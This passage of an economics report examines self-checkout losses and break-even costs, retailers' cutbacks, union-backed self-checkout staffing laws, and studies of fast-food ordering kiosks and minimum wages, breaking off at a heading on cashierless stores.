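The funders of this research had opposing interests. NCR, the largest maker of self-checkout machines, gave an additional grant for the 2018 study and had no reason to want it to find high losses. Everseen, which sells camera systems for spotting unscanned items, helped fund the 2022 survey and benefits if retailers worry about losses. The retailers supplied the figures, and Beck reports that reliable data were hard to obtain even with their cooperation. The direction of any bias is therefore unclear, but the finding that self-checkout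 increases losses was against NCR's interests.

### A break-even illustration

Self-checkout pays if it saves a store more in wages than it adds in lost stock. As a rule of thumb, Beck estimates that a store loses at least one extra cent for every dollar customers spend at fixed self-checkout machines. About half of that extra loss comes from items customers do not scan.

The rule agrees only roughly with the 2026 results. With 41% of sales going through self-checkout, it predicts an extra loss of 41 basis points, which would be a 33% increase if losses were otherwise about 1.2% of sales. ECR's estimates of average grocery losses range from 0.67% to 1.5%. At 0.67%, a 33% increase would be only about 22 basis points, and the rule's prediction would be nearly double that.

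The following store is invented, and only the loss rate comes from the 2018 study. Suppose it sells $750,000 of goods a week, a quarter of them through self-checkout. The rule then gives an extra loss of 25 basis points:

$750,000 × 0.0025 = $1,875 a week

Suppose also that the store used to schedule 1,150 cashier hours a week and can cut them by a quarter, or 287.5 hours. It needs one attendant at the machines for 16 hours a day, which takes back 112 hours. The net saving is 175.5 hours. At a labour cost of $12 an hour, the store gains

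175.5 × $12 - $1,875 = $231 a week

before paying for the machines. At $20 an hour, it gains $1,635.

Raising labour costs by two-thirds therefore makes the gain seven times as large. Over five years, ignoring interest, the store would have about $60,000 at the lower wage, and about $425,000 at the higher one, to spend on buying and maintaining the machines. Below $10.68 an hour, the store would lose money even if the machines were free.

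Small changes in the other assumptions matter as much:

| Assumption changed | Weekly gain at $12 an hour | Weekly gain at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $231 | $1,635 |
| Extra loss half as large | $1,169 | $2,573 |
| Extra loss half as large again | -$707 | $698 |
| Cashier hours cut by a fifth instead of a quarter | -$459 | $485 |
| Two attendants instead of one | -$1,113 | -$605 |

A second attendant makes the machines unprofitable at either wage, but closer supervision is one of the main ways to reduce losses. At the higher wage, the attendant would have to prevent about a third of the extra loss, or $605 a week, for the store just to break even.

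The cut in cashier hours is probably the most doubtful assumption. In the Korean stores the number of cashiers fell by about 4%, and a cut of that size would save this store 46 hours, fewer than the attendant works. Andrews's managers reported no immediate saving. On the other hand, customers who use the machines buy less per visit, so a store with a quarter of its sales going through them has more than a quarter of its customers using them, and a larger cut might be possible in time.

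The calculation also values lost goods at their full price, although the store loses only what it paid its supplier if the thief would never have bought them. The calculation leaves out changes in sales, too. Shorter queues might attract customers, but poor service might drive them away. That loss is hard to measure if the store can't tell why they left, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-Checkout a Failed Experiment?*. Staff at the machines also have less chance to ask whether customers found everything they wanted.

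In the illustration, a store that pays cashiers $12 an hour removes 287.5 hours of their work to gain $231, or about 80 cents per hour removed. That is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo mean by a so-so technology. At a wage of $20, the same machine yields $5.69 per hour removed. A chain could therefore reasonably keep self-checkout in a high-wage city and remove it from a store where wages are low and theft is common. A rise in theft could also reverse a decision that was correct when the chain made it.

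## Cutbacks, union campaigns and laws restricting self-service

Several large retailers cut back self-checkout between 2023 and 2026, although few gave it up entirely. Meanwhile, grocery unions persuaded three California cities and Rhode Island to regulate it. The retailers had already bought the machines and their customers had learned to use them, so neither the purchase price nor unfamiliarity explains the cutbacks.

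### Removal, restriction and redesign

Booths, an upmarket chain of 28 supermarkets in northern England, cut back furthest. In November 2023 it announced that it would remove self-checkout from every store except those in Keswick and Windermere, according to the BBC's *Self-service*. It had started installing the machines six years earlier to help control its wage bill, ITV News' *Booths supermarket scrapping self-checkouts to 'double down' on customer service* (2023) reports. The big chains Tesco and Sainsbury's, by contrast, had opened thousands of self-checkouts and greatly reduced their staffed tills, according to Reuters' *UK Supermarket Booths To Scrap Most Self-Service Tills*.

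Dollar General, an American discount chain, made a much larger cut. According to *Dollar General CFO says shoplifting problem is ‘well in our control’* (Estrada, 2025), the company expanded self-checkout to more than 11,000 stores in 2022, and it had self-checkout in more than 14,000 by March 2024. That month its chief executive, Todd Vasos, said the company would convert some or all of the machines in about 9,000 stores to staffed tills. In May he raised the number to 12,000. Grocery Dive reports that the company had "removed or limited" self-checkout in those stores. This wording is safer than Estrada's statement that all 12,000 lost it, because the March plan let some stores keep machines for customers with five items or fewer when queues were long.

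In March 2024, after a trial in 200 stores, Target limited self-checkout to ten items or fewer in most of its nearly 2,000 stores. Such a limit sends large baskets back to cashiers. It doesn't make customers more accurate per item, but they have fewer chances to make a mistake with a small basket.

Walmart has removed self-checkout from individual stores, including three in New Mexico in 2023 and one each in Shrewsbury, Missouri, and Cleveland in 2024. Retail Systems' *Walmart Removing Self-Checkout* (2025) adds a store in Los Angeles, which makes six known complete removals by October 2025. In March 2026 the company brought back cashiers at its South Philadelphia store, the only one of its five in the city to change, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The removals drew a lot of press coverage for so few stores. According to American Banker's *The state of self-checkout at major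 retail stores*, Walmart said in 2024 that almost all its stores still offered self-checkout.

Other retailers have tried to fix the machines instead. Tesco has tested one that doesn't require customers to scan anything, according to Which?'s *Unexpected item in bagging area*. Sainsbury's was working with the manufacturer NCR on AI for its scan-and-go system, so that staff would need to recheck fewer baskets.

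Self-checkout was still growing when the cutbacks began. Its share of transactions nearly doubled between 2018 and 2021, to 30%, according to a survey of retailers by the food industry group FMI, cited in Fortune (2024). The 54% share in the international study of June 2026 covers different retailers, so it can't be used to measure growth since 2021, but it doesn't suggest that retailers are generally abandoning self-checkout.

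### Did removing the machines reduce theft?

Dollar General's main stated reason for cutting back self-checkout was theft. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, its shrink (lost inventory) was 68 basis points lower than a year earlier, or about $70 million on sales of $10.3 billion. The company had used AI to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases and find the stores with the most theft and missed scans, so it had some basis for choosing where to cut back.

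The machines may not have been responsible, however. In the next quarter the improvement was 61 basis points, but Dollar General's chief financial officer, Kelly Dilts, told analysts that stores without self-checkout were seeing "similar levels of improvement" to those that had removed it (*DG Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). The stores without machines are in effect a control group, so if losses fell by about the same amount in both groups, removing the machines made almost no difference.

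Dilts gave no figures for the two groups, and theft might have been getting worse faster in the stores that lost their machines. But Dollar General was making many other changes at the time. It dropped 1,000 products, held less stock, kept its employees for longer, ran an incentive programme to reduce shrink and, according to Retail Dive, had improved the layout of its stores. The size of the improvement also suggests that other changes mattered. By Beck's rule of thumb, self-checkout loses about one extra cent per dollar of sales, so removing it would save 68 basis points only if the removed machines had handled 68% of the whole chain's sales.

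The decision may still have been a good one. Vasos planned to keep self-checkout in only a few stores, mainly busy ones with low losses, according to Supermarket News. Self-checkout is most likely to break even in those stores, because a busy store spreads an attendant's wages over more sales and a store with little theft keeps more of the saving.

Walmart removed the self-checkout machines from its Shrewsbury store in the spring of 2024. Police recorded 509 calls there between January and May 2024 and 183 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 64%, and arrests fell by more than half, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Walmart reverses course on self-checkout in some stores* (2025). The earlier period probably includes some weeks without the machines, so the true fall may have been larger.

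Calls to the police are an imperfect measure of theft, though, because they also depend on how often employees notice and report it. The store was also an extreme case, and a store with an exceptionally bad year will often have a better one next, whatever its managers do. There is no similar store that kept its machines to compare it with. Calls fell enough that removing the machines probably helped, but this is weak evidence of what would happen at an ordinary Walmart.

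Target presented its self-checkout item limit as a way to speed up checkout. Its *Express Self-Checkout is Getting Guests on Their Way Sooner* (2025) reports that transactions became nearly 8% faster across self-checkout and staffed tills combined. This figure is more informative than the claim from Target's trial that self-checkout was "twice as fast", which could be true simply because the customers using it had fewer items. Cashiers usually scan faster than customers, so moving large baskets to them should save time overall, but it should also cost more in wages, and Target gives no figure for that.

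### What customers want

Retailers often say they removed machines because customers asked them to, but they rarely publish the feedback. Walmart cited customers and employees in similar words in Missouri in 2024 and Philadelphia in 2026. Dollar General said its customers preferred to have an employee at the front of the store, but an attendant beside the machines could also meet that preference. Nigel Murray, the managing director of Booths, was more specific, saying customers had found the machines slow, unreliable and impersonal.

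Better machines or more attendants could address complaints that self-checkout is slow and unreliable, but only a cashier is likely to satisfy people who want conversation. A petition asking Tesco to stop replacing people with machines had gained more than 243,000 signatures by November 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Its organiser, Pat McCarthy, lived alone and enjoyed chatting with the staff. The petition shows that many people object strongly, but it did not record the views of shoppers who like self-checkout.

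In Target's own customer surveys, its Net Promoter Score was 5 points higher for waiting times and 3 points higher for interactions with staff a year after the ten-item limit began. This score is normally the percentage of customers who give a rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who give 6 or less. Target also reports that more customers were "choosing" staffed tills, but customers with more than ten items had to use them. The higher scores are better evidence that customers were satisfied, although Target did not publish the scores themselves or the number of people surveyed.

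Habit can also make the machines hard to remove. Which?, a British consumer group, reports one academic's view that self-checkout has made shoppers more impatient with queues. It also notes that the two stores where Booths kept self-checkout were its busiest. Booths' managing director said "We're not great fans of self-checkouts", but the company apparently found them useful when many people wanted to pay at once.

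### From jobs to public safety

In 2019 the Oregon branch of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, proposed a ballot initiative to limit each grocery store to two self-checkout machines. The branch wanted to stop stores from relying on the machines instead of employees. The measure did not reach the November 2020 ballot, according to Rosenquist and Stilley's *From Long Beach to Providence*.

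The later campaigns have mostly sought minimum staffing instead of a cap on machines. Their main organiser is the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents many grocery employees. In 2024 it supported a California bill, SB 1446, that would have required one employee for every two machines. Supporters argued that self-checkout reduced the need for staff, undermined good jobs and made stores less secure. Grocers and chambers of commerce replied that the state was interfering in how they ran their businesses and raising costs for retailers already under strain. The bill failed in the state Assembly.

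The union then turned to cities. In April 2025 the council of Long Beach, a city south of Los Angeles, asked its staff to study a similar rule. The campaign for the rule emphasised theft and violence. In UFCW Local 324's *Long Beach Becomes First City in the Nation* (2025), a cashier at the supermarket chain Vons said that employees often had to handle thefts and tense confrontations alone. Derek Smith, Local 324's political director, told LAist that some workers were overseeing five or six machines.

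The emphasis on safety also made legal sense, because a Californian city can regulate businesses to protect public health, safety and welfare. But it must show a reasonable factual connection between the rule and that aim. The city manager, Thomas Modica, examined the evidence for such a connection and reported in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (2025) that the city had no data linking theft to self-checkout, because nobody recorded which kind of till a thief had used. Police counted 1,705 shoplifting cases in 2023 and 2,519 in 2024, a rise of 48%. In the first months of 2025, before any ordinance, the number was 8% lower than a year earlier.

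Supporters of the rule therefore relied on evidence from elsewhere, and may have misread some of it. Modica records their claim that self-checkout accounts for nearly half of all malicious losses in retail. But in ECR Retail Loss's survey of 93 companies, which the council proposal appears to cite, retailers thought that 48% of their *self-checkout losses* were malicious. The proposal itself put self-checkout at 20 to 25% of all losses, which is still a substantial share. If supporters did misread the survey, their claim attributes about twice as much theft to self-checkout as the survey supports.

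### The stores that switched off their machines

Long Beach adopted a slightly weaker rule than first proposed, requiring one employee for every three machines instead of every two. Nearby Costa Mesa and Santa Ana passed their own ordinances in 2026. Rhode Island became the first state with such a law in June 2026.

| Place | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | 22 September 2025 | One employee per three machines; at least one staffed till; 15-item limit |
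| Costa Mesa | April 2026 | At least one staffed till; signs advising a limit of about 15 items |
| Santa Ana | 18 June 2026 | One employee per three machines; at least one staffed till; 15-item limit |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | One staffed till per three machines between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. |

Rosenquist and Stilley, who write for an employment law firm, describe the three city ordinances as almost identical. But the official summary in the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* lists no requirement for one employee per three machines. The cities also require stores to prohibit self-checkout purchases of alcohol, tobacco and goods kept in locked cabinets.

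Many Long Beach stores responded by closing their self-checkout machines, although they were still allowed to use them. Four Vons stores had done so within days, according to KABC's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (2025). Nearly a year later, the city surveyed managers or corporate representatives of 13 stores. Ten said they had closed self-checkout completely, and the other three had restricted it, according to the Long Beach Post.

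The cost of another attendant may explain much of this. One employee commonly watches four machines, so a store with four would have to turn one off or pay a second attendant. In the hypothetical store described earlier, a second attendant made the machines unprofitable even at a labour cost of $20 an hour. It would make sense for a store like that to close its machines, provided its cashiers could handle the customers.

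The penalties gave retailers another reason to be cautious. Customers and employees can sue a store that breaks the rules, as Cal Peculiarities (2025) explains, and penalties can reach $1,000 per employee per day. Costa Mesa counts all of a store's employees, so a store with 100 could face $100,000 a day if it failed to correct a violation within the 15 days allowed. Some rules are easy to break by accident. Long Beach retailers complained that counting each piece of produce or a bottle deposit as an item could put a customer over the 15-item limit.

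Stores kept the machines closed for nearly a year, which suggests that retailers found either the rules too expensive or the legal risk too high. The closures could also have been a protest, since grocers knew that other cities were considering similar laws and longer queues might turn shoppers against such laws, but that would be easier to believe if most stores had reopened their machines after a few weeks.

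The effects on workers and customers are less clear. Retailers reported longer queues and fewer open tills. Some also said they had more employees around the checkout, but stores could have moved them from other jobs without scheduling more hours. Union representatives said the law had lightened their members' workload and made stores safer. The survey did not measure theft, so nobody can yet say whether the ordinance achieved its main stated purpose.

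### Rhode Island's compromise

Rhode Island's proposed limits on self-checkout became milder with each version. A 2024 bill would have limited stores to six self-checkout machines and required one staffed till for each, according to My Backyard News' *Senate OKs Lawson bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts*. The 2026 bill initially set a cap of eight machines and required one staffed till for every two, according to LegiPlex (2026). The final version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), has no cap and requires one staffed till for every three machines in use.

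Supporters of this law spoke openly about jobs. Representative Megan Cotter, a sponsor, said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026) that stores used self-checkout to cut cashiers' hours, which left many cashiers dependent on food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Her co-sponsor, Valarie Lawson, emphasised that the machines can be hard for elderly shoppers to use. Governor Dan McKee thanked the local UFCW branch for getting the bill passed.

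Rhode Island's law is likely to cause fewer closures than Long Beach's. A Long Beach attendant mostly supervises, whereas a cashier at a staffed till in Rhode Island serves customers, so the store gets more for the wages it pays. A supermarket that already opens two staffed tills alongside six machines meets the required ratio without hiring anybody. But anyone monitoring the machines must have no other duties, so a store where a cashier does both jobs would need another person.

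Rhode Island's fines are also much smaller. A store gets only a warning for its first violation. After that, it pays four hours' wages for each day of violation, at the rate of its highest-paid hourly clerk, up to $500. The staffing ratio applies for 12 hours a day, so if all clerks earn the same, a store that leaves one required till unstaffed all day saves 12 hours' wages and pays a fine equal to four hours' wages. The fine alone would be a weak deterrent, but a store that still fails to comply 30 days after notice also breaks the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

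By mid-2026, similar bills in Connecticut and Washington had died when their legislative sessions ended, while proposals were still pending in California, Massachusetts, Ohio, New York City and Anaheim. The current California bill, SB 442, drops the earlier ratio and would only require stores to keep one staffed till open whenever self-checkout is available.

### Petrol pumps and ticket offices

The checkout laws are too new to show whether such rules merely delay self-service, but older bans on self-service petrol in two American states provide more evidence. New Jersey banned it in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, both citing safety. Drivers in most of the country were filling their own tanks by the 1980s, but Oregon didn't allow self-service statewide until 2023, when New Jersey still had its ban. Since the pumps had worked elsewhere for decades, the law was holding back self-service in these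 states, rather than any problem with the machines' reliability.

*Customer-Employee Substitution* (Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek, 2017) used census records of American petrol stations from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than otherwise similar full-service stations. A ban that keeps every station on full service would therefore require about a third more attendants per pump than self-service does (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). The effect on total employment could be smaller, because higher costs might leave a state with fewer pumps. The data also predate the spread of pumps that take card payments, which further reduced attendants' work.

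Oregon relaxed its ban on self-service fuel in stages, starting with rural counties, where it was harder to keep an attendant on duty at night. A 2023 law lets stations in the more populous counties make up to half of their pumps self-service, but they must still offer attendant service and charge the same price for both. The ban prevented self-service in most of the state for about 70 years, and the new law still limits how much labour a station can save.

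A similar dispute arose on England's railways, but only after most customers had stopped buying tickets at ticket offices. In July 2023 train companies proposed to close most of the country's roughly 1,000 station ticket offices and move staff onto platforms and concourses. According to the Rail Delivery Group, which represented the companies, the offices were selling about 12% of tickets, down from 85% in the mid-1990s. Railway unions and disability groups opposed the plan.

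The companies had to consult the passenger watchdogs Transport Focus and London TravelWatch before closing the offices. The watchdogs received about 750,000 responses and objected to all the proposals on 31 October 2023. They were concerned about whether disabled passengers could get help and whether people could still buy the tickets they needed. The government then asked the companies to withdraw the plan. Machines, websites and phones had already taken over most ticket sales, so the decision did little to slow their use. It preserved staffed counters for the remaining passengers, and the companies still had to pay for those counters even though most people bought tickets another way.

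## Ordering kiosks in fast-food restaurants

About 20% of McDonald's restaurants in the United States had ordering kiosks in 2017, and 72% had them in 2019, according to Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2021), in *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through*. They tested whether higher minimum wages brought kiosks to McDonald's sooner and found no sign that they did, although people often attribute fast-food kiosks to rising minimum wages, which make counter employees more expensive relative to machines.

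### What the kiosk does

At a counter, an employee asks what the customer wants, keys in the order and takes the money. At a kiosk, the customer chooses items from a menu on a touch screen, changes any ingredients and pays by card. The order then goes to the kitchen as it would from the till. As with self-checkout, most of the employee's work moves to the customer.

Unlike self-checkout, a kiosk creates little opportunity for theft, because customers get their food from an employee after paying. It therefore needs much less supervision.

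Employees still cook the food, put orders together, hand them over and clean the restaurant. They also serve drive-through customers, who don't use the kiosks. Some chains are automating kitchen work separately. *Let Them Eat Big Macs®, Crunchwraps®, and Whoppers®* (Owen, Ripley-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the salad chain Sweetgreen said half of its new restaurants would have an automated system for assembling meals.

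### Two years of rapid installation

The basic technology was already available to McDonald's. Many supermarkets had used self-checkout for more than a decade, and a restaurant menu is much shorter than a supermarket's product list.

McDonald's installed kiosks as part of a remodelling programme that it ran with its franchisees, the independent owners of about 90% of its American restaurants. The programme also included redesigned interiors, table service and ordering by phone app. These changes made each other more useful. Remodelling made room for the kiosks, and kiosk and app orders could use much of the same software for menus, payment and sending orders to the kitchen. With table service, customers who ordered at a kiosk did not have to crowd around the counter to wait for their food.

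McDonald's and its franchisees had different reasons to want kiosks. The fees that franchisees pay the company depend largely on sales, so McDonald's gains when customers order more, even if the kiosks save no labour. A franchisee, who pays the restaurant's wages, needs the extra profit and any wage savings to cover the cost of the kiosks. Ashenfelter and Jurajda found that kiosks spread at a similar pace in franchised and company-owned restaurants, which suggests that the chain's plans mattered more than each owner's calculation.

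The share of restaurants with kiosks rose from 2017 to 2019, passing through 53% in 2018, and then barely changed, reaching 73% in 2020. This pause is poor evidence that adoption had reached a ceiling, because the pandemic had disrupted the business. In 2020, 84% of the restaurants surveyed were serving customers only by drive-through and delivery. Most of the kiosks were therefore unused in closed dining rooms, although the restaurants still counted as adopters.

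### Larger orders and kitchen work

McDonald's has described kiosks as a way to serve customers better and sell more, more than as a way to avoid labour costs. According to Reason, company spokesperson Terri Hickey said that customers seemed more likely to place larger orders at a kiosk, and that restaurants were moving some employees to table service and to helping guests. The company had an obvious interest in denying that it was replacing people, and it gave no sales figures with these statements.

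Kiosks could plausibly lead to larger orders, because a screen can offer every customer a side dish or a bigger drink. *Deception by Design* (2026) examined the McDonald's kiosk for "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the expense of customers' free or informed choice. It concluded that kiosks like this one deserve closer attention from regulators. An audit of the screens can show how a kiosk might encourage people to order too much, but it can't measure how much more they buy.

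Better evidence on sales comes from tablets on restaurant tables. A study summarised by Yoon (2023), in *Technology adoption and jobs*, found that these devices increased the average sale and shortened meals. However, the tablets let seated customers order more or pay without waiting for a server, so the result may not apply to a fast-food counter. If McDonald's kiosks did increase the average bill, higher prices were probably not the reason, because Ashenfelter and Jurajda found that restaurants with and without kiosks charged almost exactly the same for a Big Mac in 2018.

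Kiosks can also move a queue from ordering to pickup without shortening it. Suppose one employee takes 60 orders an hour and the kitchen can prepare 80. Four kiosks, at which each customer takes two and a half minutes, can accept 96 orders an hour. The restaurant can now serve 80 customers an hour instead of 60, but if 96 order, the line of people waiting for food grows by 16 every hour. The manager may do best to move the counter employee to the kitchen. The restaurant would then sell more food with the same number of employees, and a count of jobs would show no effect. At quiet times, when the kitchen has spare capacity, the kiosks could save labour only if the manager scheduled fewer people.

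### Staffing in Korean restaurants

Yoon's own study used a government-backed survey of 12,224 restaurants in South Korea between 2018 and 2021, when the share with a kiosk rose from 1.7% to 5.5%. The 448 restaurants with kiosks had about three times as many daily visitors as the others, as expected if a kiosk is worthwhile only above a certain volume of business. Yoon therefore compared restaurants of the same type, in the same area and year, and adjusted for sales, customer numbers and use of other technology.

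The study found no significant difference in the number of paid employees, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Restaurants with kiosks had an estimated 0.9 more full-time employees, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5, and the average restaurant had only 1.5. A more precise estimate, which gives less weight to the largest restaurants, also shows no fall.

Two other differences were clearer. Restaurants with kiosks had fewer unpaid family workers, by about one for every eight restaurants, and their part-time employees earned about 14% less a month. Yoon interprets the lower pay as a fall in the value of less skilled work, but part of it may be because these employees worked about 6% fewer days a month, although that difference could be due to chance.

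The survey sampled different restaurants each year, so Yoon could not compare the same restaurant before and after it installed a kiosk. Owners who wanted to keep labour costs down may have been more likely both to buy kiosks and to pay part-time employees less. Yoon found similar results after matching each restaurant that had a kiosk to a similar one that did not, but matching cannot account for an owner's attitude to labour costs if the survey did not record it.

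### Did minimum wages bring the kiosks?

McDonald's is a good place to test the minimum-wage explanation because its restaurants do nearly the same work with the same equipment. Ashenfelter and Jurajda surveyed about 10,000 of them by telephone every year from 2016 to 2020, covering 71% to 80% of the chain's American restaurants. They asked about the price of a Big Mac, the hourly pay of basic crew and, from 2017, touch-screen ordering. State and local governments raised minimum wages about 300 times between 2010 and 2020, mostly after 2015.

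They compared restaurants where the minimum wage rose with restaurants where it did not, using the equation

K_it = α + β ln(MW_it) + δ_i + φ_t + ε_it

Here K_it is 1 if restaurant i introduced kiosks in year t and 0 if it still had none, and MW_it is the minimum wage it faced. The term δ_i captures anything about a restaurant that stays the same from year to year, and φ_t captures anything that affects all restaurants equally in a given year. The constant is α, and ε_it is the unexplained variation. If higher minimum wages speed up kiosk adoption, β should be positive.

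The estimate was -0.179 (standard error 0.086), which means that a restaurant facing a 10% higher minimum wage was about 1.7 percentage points less likely to introduce kiosks in a given year. There is no obvious reason why higher wages would discourage kiosks, so this is probably a coincidence of timing, and it is not evidence for the usual claim that higher minimum wages encourage them.

Restaurants might take longer than a year or two to respond to higher wages, so Ashenfelter and Jurajda also compared 2010, when they assumed that no restaurant had kiosks, with 2020. The estimated effect was -0.002, with a standard error of 0.031. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, a 25% increase in the minimum wage would have raised the share of restaurants with kiosks by only about 1.3 percentage points.

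The effect is less certain for restaurants covered by city and county minimum wages. The estimate was positive but very imprecise. It is compatible with a 10% increase in the minimum wage making kiosks anywhere from 2.5 percentage points less likely to 7 points more likely in a given year.

Restaurants also raised prices to cover higher wages. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised crew pay by about 7% and the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4%, enough to recover most or all of the extra cost. A machine that saved money would still have been worth buying, but owners were under less pressure to find one. The published version, *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2022), reaches the same conclusion about kiosks. As NPR's *What McDonald's Shows About The Minimum Wage* points out, the two economists could not get data on hiring and firing, so neither version settles whether minimum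 wages reduced employment.

### How a national plan could hide the effect

A comparison between restaurants can detect the effect of wages on kiosk adoption only if local wages influenced which restaurants got kiosks, or when. If McDonald's decided for the whole chain, wages could have caused the rollout and the comparison would not show it.

Suppose kiosks cost a restaurant $10,000 a year and save 1,000 hours of work. At a wage of $9 an hour they save only $9,000, so the chain installs none. The minimum wage then rises to $13 in half the country. The average saving per restaurant is now $11,000, and the chain, which wants all its restaurants to look alike, puts kiosks in every one. The wage rise caused all the installations, but half of them are in places where wages stayed the same. In the equation above, φ_t would absorb the whole effect and β would be zero.

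Something like this may have happened. The average state minimum wage rose from $7.43 in 2010 to $9.20 in 2020, and executives could have expected further increases. But the numbers in the example are invented, and the survey doesn't show that wages persuaded McDonald's to start the programme. Its results are equally consistent with the company wanting larger orders.

The study therefore rules out a simple version of the claim, in which each restaurant replaces its counter staff when its local minimum wage rises, but wages may still have affected the national decision. The same difficulty arose in judging whether operators' wages affected AT&T's conversion to automatic switching.

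### Minimum wages and other machines

Evidence from other industries gives the minimum-wage explanation more support. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, studied Americans with no more than a high-school education, using employment surveys from 1980 to 2015. They classified occupations by "routine task intensity", which they calculated as

RTI = ln(R) - ln(M) - ln(A)

where R, M and A measure how much routine, manual and abstract work an occupation involves. They counted a job as automatable if its occupation was in the top third on this scale, and tested whether the share of such jobs fell when a state raised its minimum wage.

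A 10% increase in the minimum wage reduced the share of automatable jobs slightly, by about 0.3 percentage points from an average of 30%. The reduction was larger in manufacturing. There was also weaker evidence that people in automatable jobs became more likely to be out of work.

These results don't contradict the McDonald's study. Lordan and Neumark inferred automation from changes in the kinds of jobs people held, but some of those changes might have happened because employers moved the work elsewhere or stopped doing it. Their opening example is a supermarket replacing cashiers with self-checkout, but their estimates for retail and for services were too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero. They did not report fast food separately, and their data end two years before the McDonald's kiosk figures begin. They also acknowledge that self-service can replace employees in tasks that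 are hard to automate, because the customer does the work. A measure of how routine a job is could miss this kind of replacement.

*People versus machines in the UK* (Lordan, 2019) found a modest effect in the same direction in Britain, and a larger one in more recent years. Two American studies measured technology more directly. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* (Dai and Qiu) found that after large increases in state minimum wages, workplaces added $10,328 to $66,808 a year to their information technology budgets. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compared similar manufacturers on either side of state borders and found that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% of its average level.

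Minimum wages can thus encourage automation, even though they do not explain which McDonald's restaurants got kiosks. A factory owner can weigh a robot's cost against local wages, but McDonald's franchisees were choosing within a nationwide kiosk programme.

### California's $20 wage

California provided a clearer test in April 2024, when it raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour for fast-food chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. Economists have studied the effect on employment closely but still disagree about it.

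*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that after two years the law had reduced fast-food employment by about 3.5%. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) finds that the law raised wages by about 7%. A standard comparison with other states implies that employment fell by about 1.3%, but giving more weight to places whose earlier trends resembled California's reduces the estimated fall to 0.3%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what would have happened in California without the law.

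Hours may have fallen more than jobs. Hitanshu Pandit of Northeastern University used phone-location data from just over 10,000 fast-food restaurants, counting phones that stayed for at least four hours as employees. Staffing measured this way fell by 8%, starting after the governor signed the law in September 2023, according to Northeastern Global News' *What happened after the fast-food pay raise in California?* (2026). The method may exaggerate the fall, because an employee whose shift is cut from five hours to three and a half is no longer counted.

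Surveys of employees suggest the opposite. Schneider and Harknett (2024) used responses from 3,420 Californian fast-food workers, retail workers in the state, and workers elsewhere in the West. A report from the same research group found no reduction in the number of workers per shift, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

Some of the most quoted figures come from organisations with a stake in the argument. The office of the Governor of California (2026) publicised a University of California, Berkeley study that found no job losses and a 6-cent price increase on a $4 hamburger. Fortune (2026) reports that the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, put the loss at 18,000 jobs relative to the rest of the labour market.

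Even if the larger estimates are right, they are not evidence of automation, because a restaurant can also cut employment by closing earlier or scheduling fewer people on each shift. A restaurant that does install kiosks may keep its counter staff and move them to the kitchen.

The evidence about kiosks is mostly anecdotal. Owen and colleagues interviewed owners and managers in Santa Cruz in late 2024 and concluded that Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell were investing in kiosks because of California's minimum-wage law. One Burger King franchisee had cut employees' hours from 61 to 48 per day within a year. The study had no comparison group outside California, although the chains were national. McDonald's, Panera Bread and Shake Shack had introduced automated ordering years before the law, according to RetailWire's *Fast-Food Restaurants May Replace Workers With Kiosks Due to Minimum Wage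 Rise* (2024). A later study by the same university covered more than 100 outlets and again listed kiosks among the law's consequences, according to CalMatters (2026).

Companies that sell restaurant technology told Food On Demand that demand for kiosks was growing across the country but was highest in California. This compares California with other states, but it is weak evidence. The sellers benefit if restaurants believe a higher wage makes kiosks necessary, and California might have had the highest demand anyway because it is the most populous state.

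Judging by the price of a kiosk, a $4 increase in the hourly wage should have changed few decisions. Owen and colleagues put the price at $5,000 or more. Spread over five years, $5,000 is $2.74 a day, so the kiosk pays for itself if it saves about 10 minutes of paid work a day at $16 an hour, or about 8 minutes at $20. Only a restaurant that expected to save between 8 and 10 minutes would change its decision. Installation, software and repairs raise both thresholds, but the higher wage still lowers the time required by only a fifth. Saving a few minutes also saves no money unless the manager can schedule fewer hours. Whether a restaurant can reorganise its shifts and fit kiosks into its building probably matters more than whether it pays $16 or $20.

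### Kiosks in 2026

By March 2026 McDonald's had more than 130,000 kiosks worldwide, about three per restaurant. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that Burger King and Taco Bell had also invested in them. Some chains are now testing AI voice ordering at the drive-through, which kiosks don't serve.

Restaurants with kiosks differ greatly in how much they use them. At the Taco Bell that Owen and colleagues visited in Santa Cruz, customers inside could order only at a kiosk, and the restaurant displayed no other menu.

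## Cashierless stores and AI order-taking

At a self-checkout or a kiosk, the customer enters each item. Two newer systems do that work with machine learning. Amazon's Just Walk Out detects what shoppers take from the shelves and charges them when they leave. Voice AI takes spoken orders at fast-food drive-throughs. Both had well-publicised setbacks in 2024, when Amazon removed Just Walk Out from its American supermarkets and McDonald's ended a trial of voice ordering with IBM. A company may drop a machine because it can't yet do the job, so these setbacks are not necessarily examples of slow diffusion.

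### How Just Walk Out works

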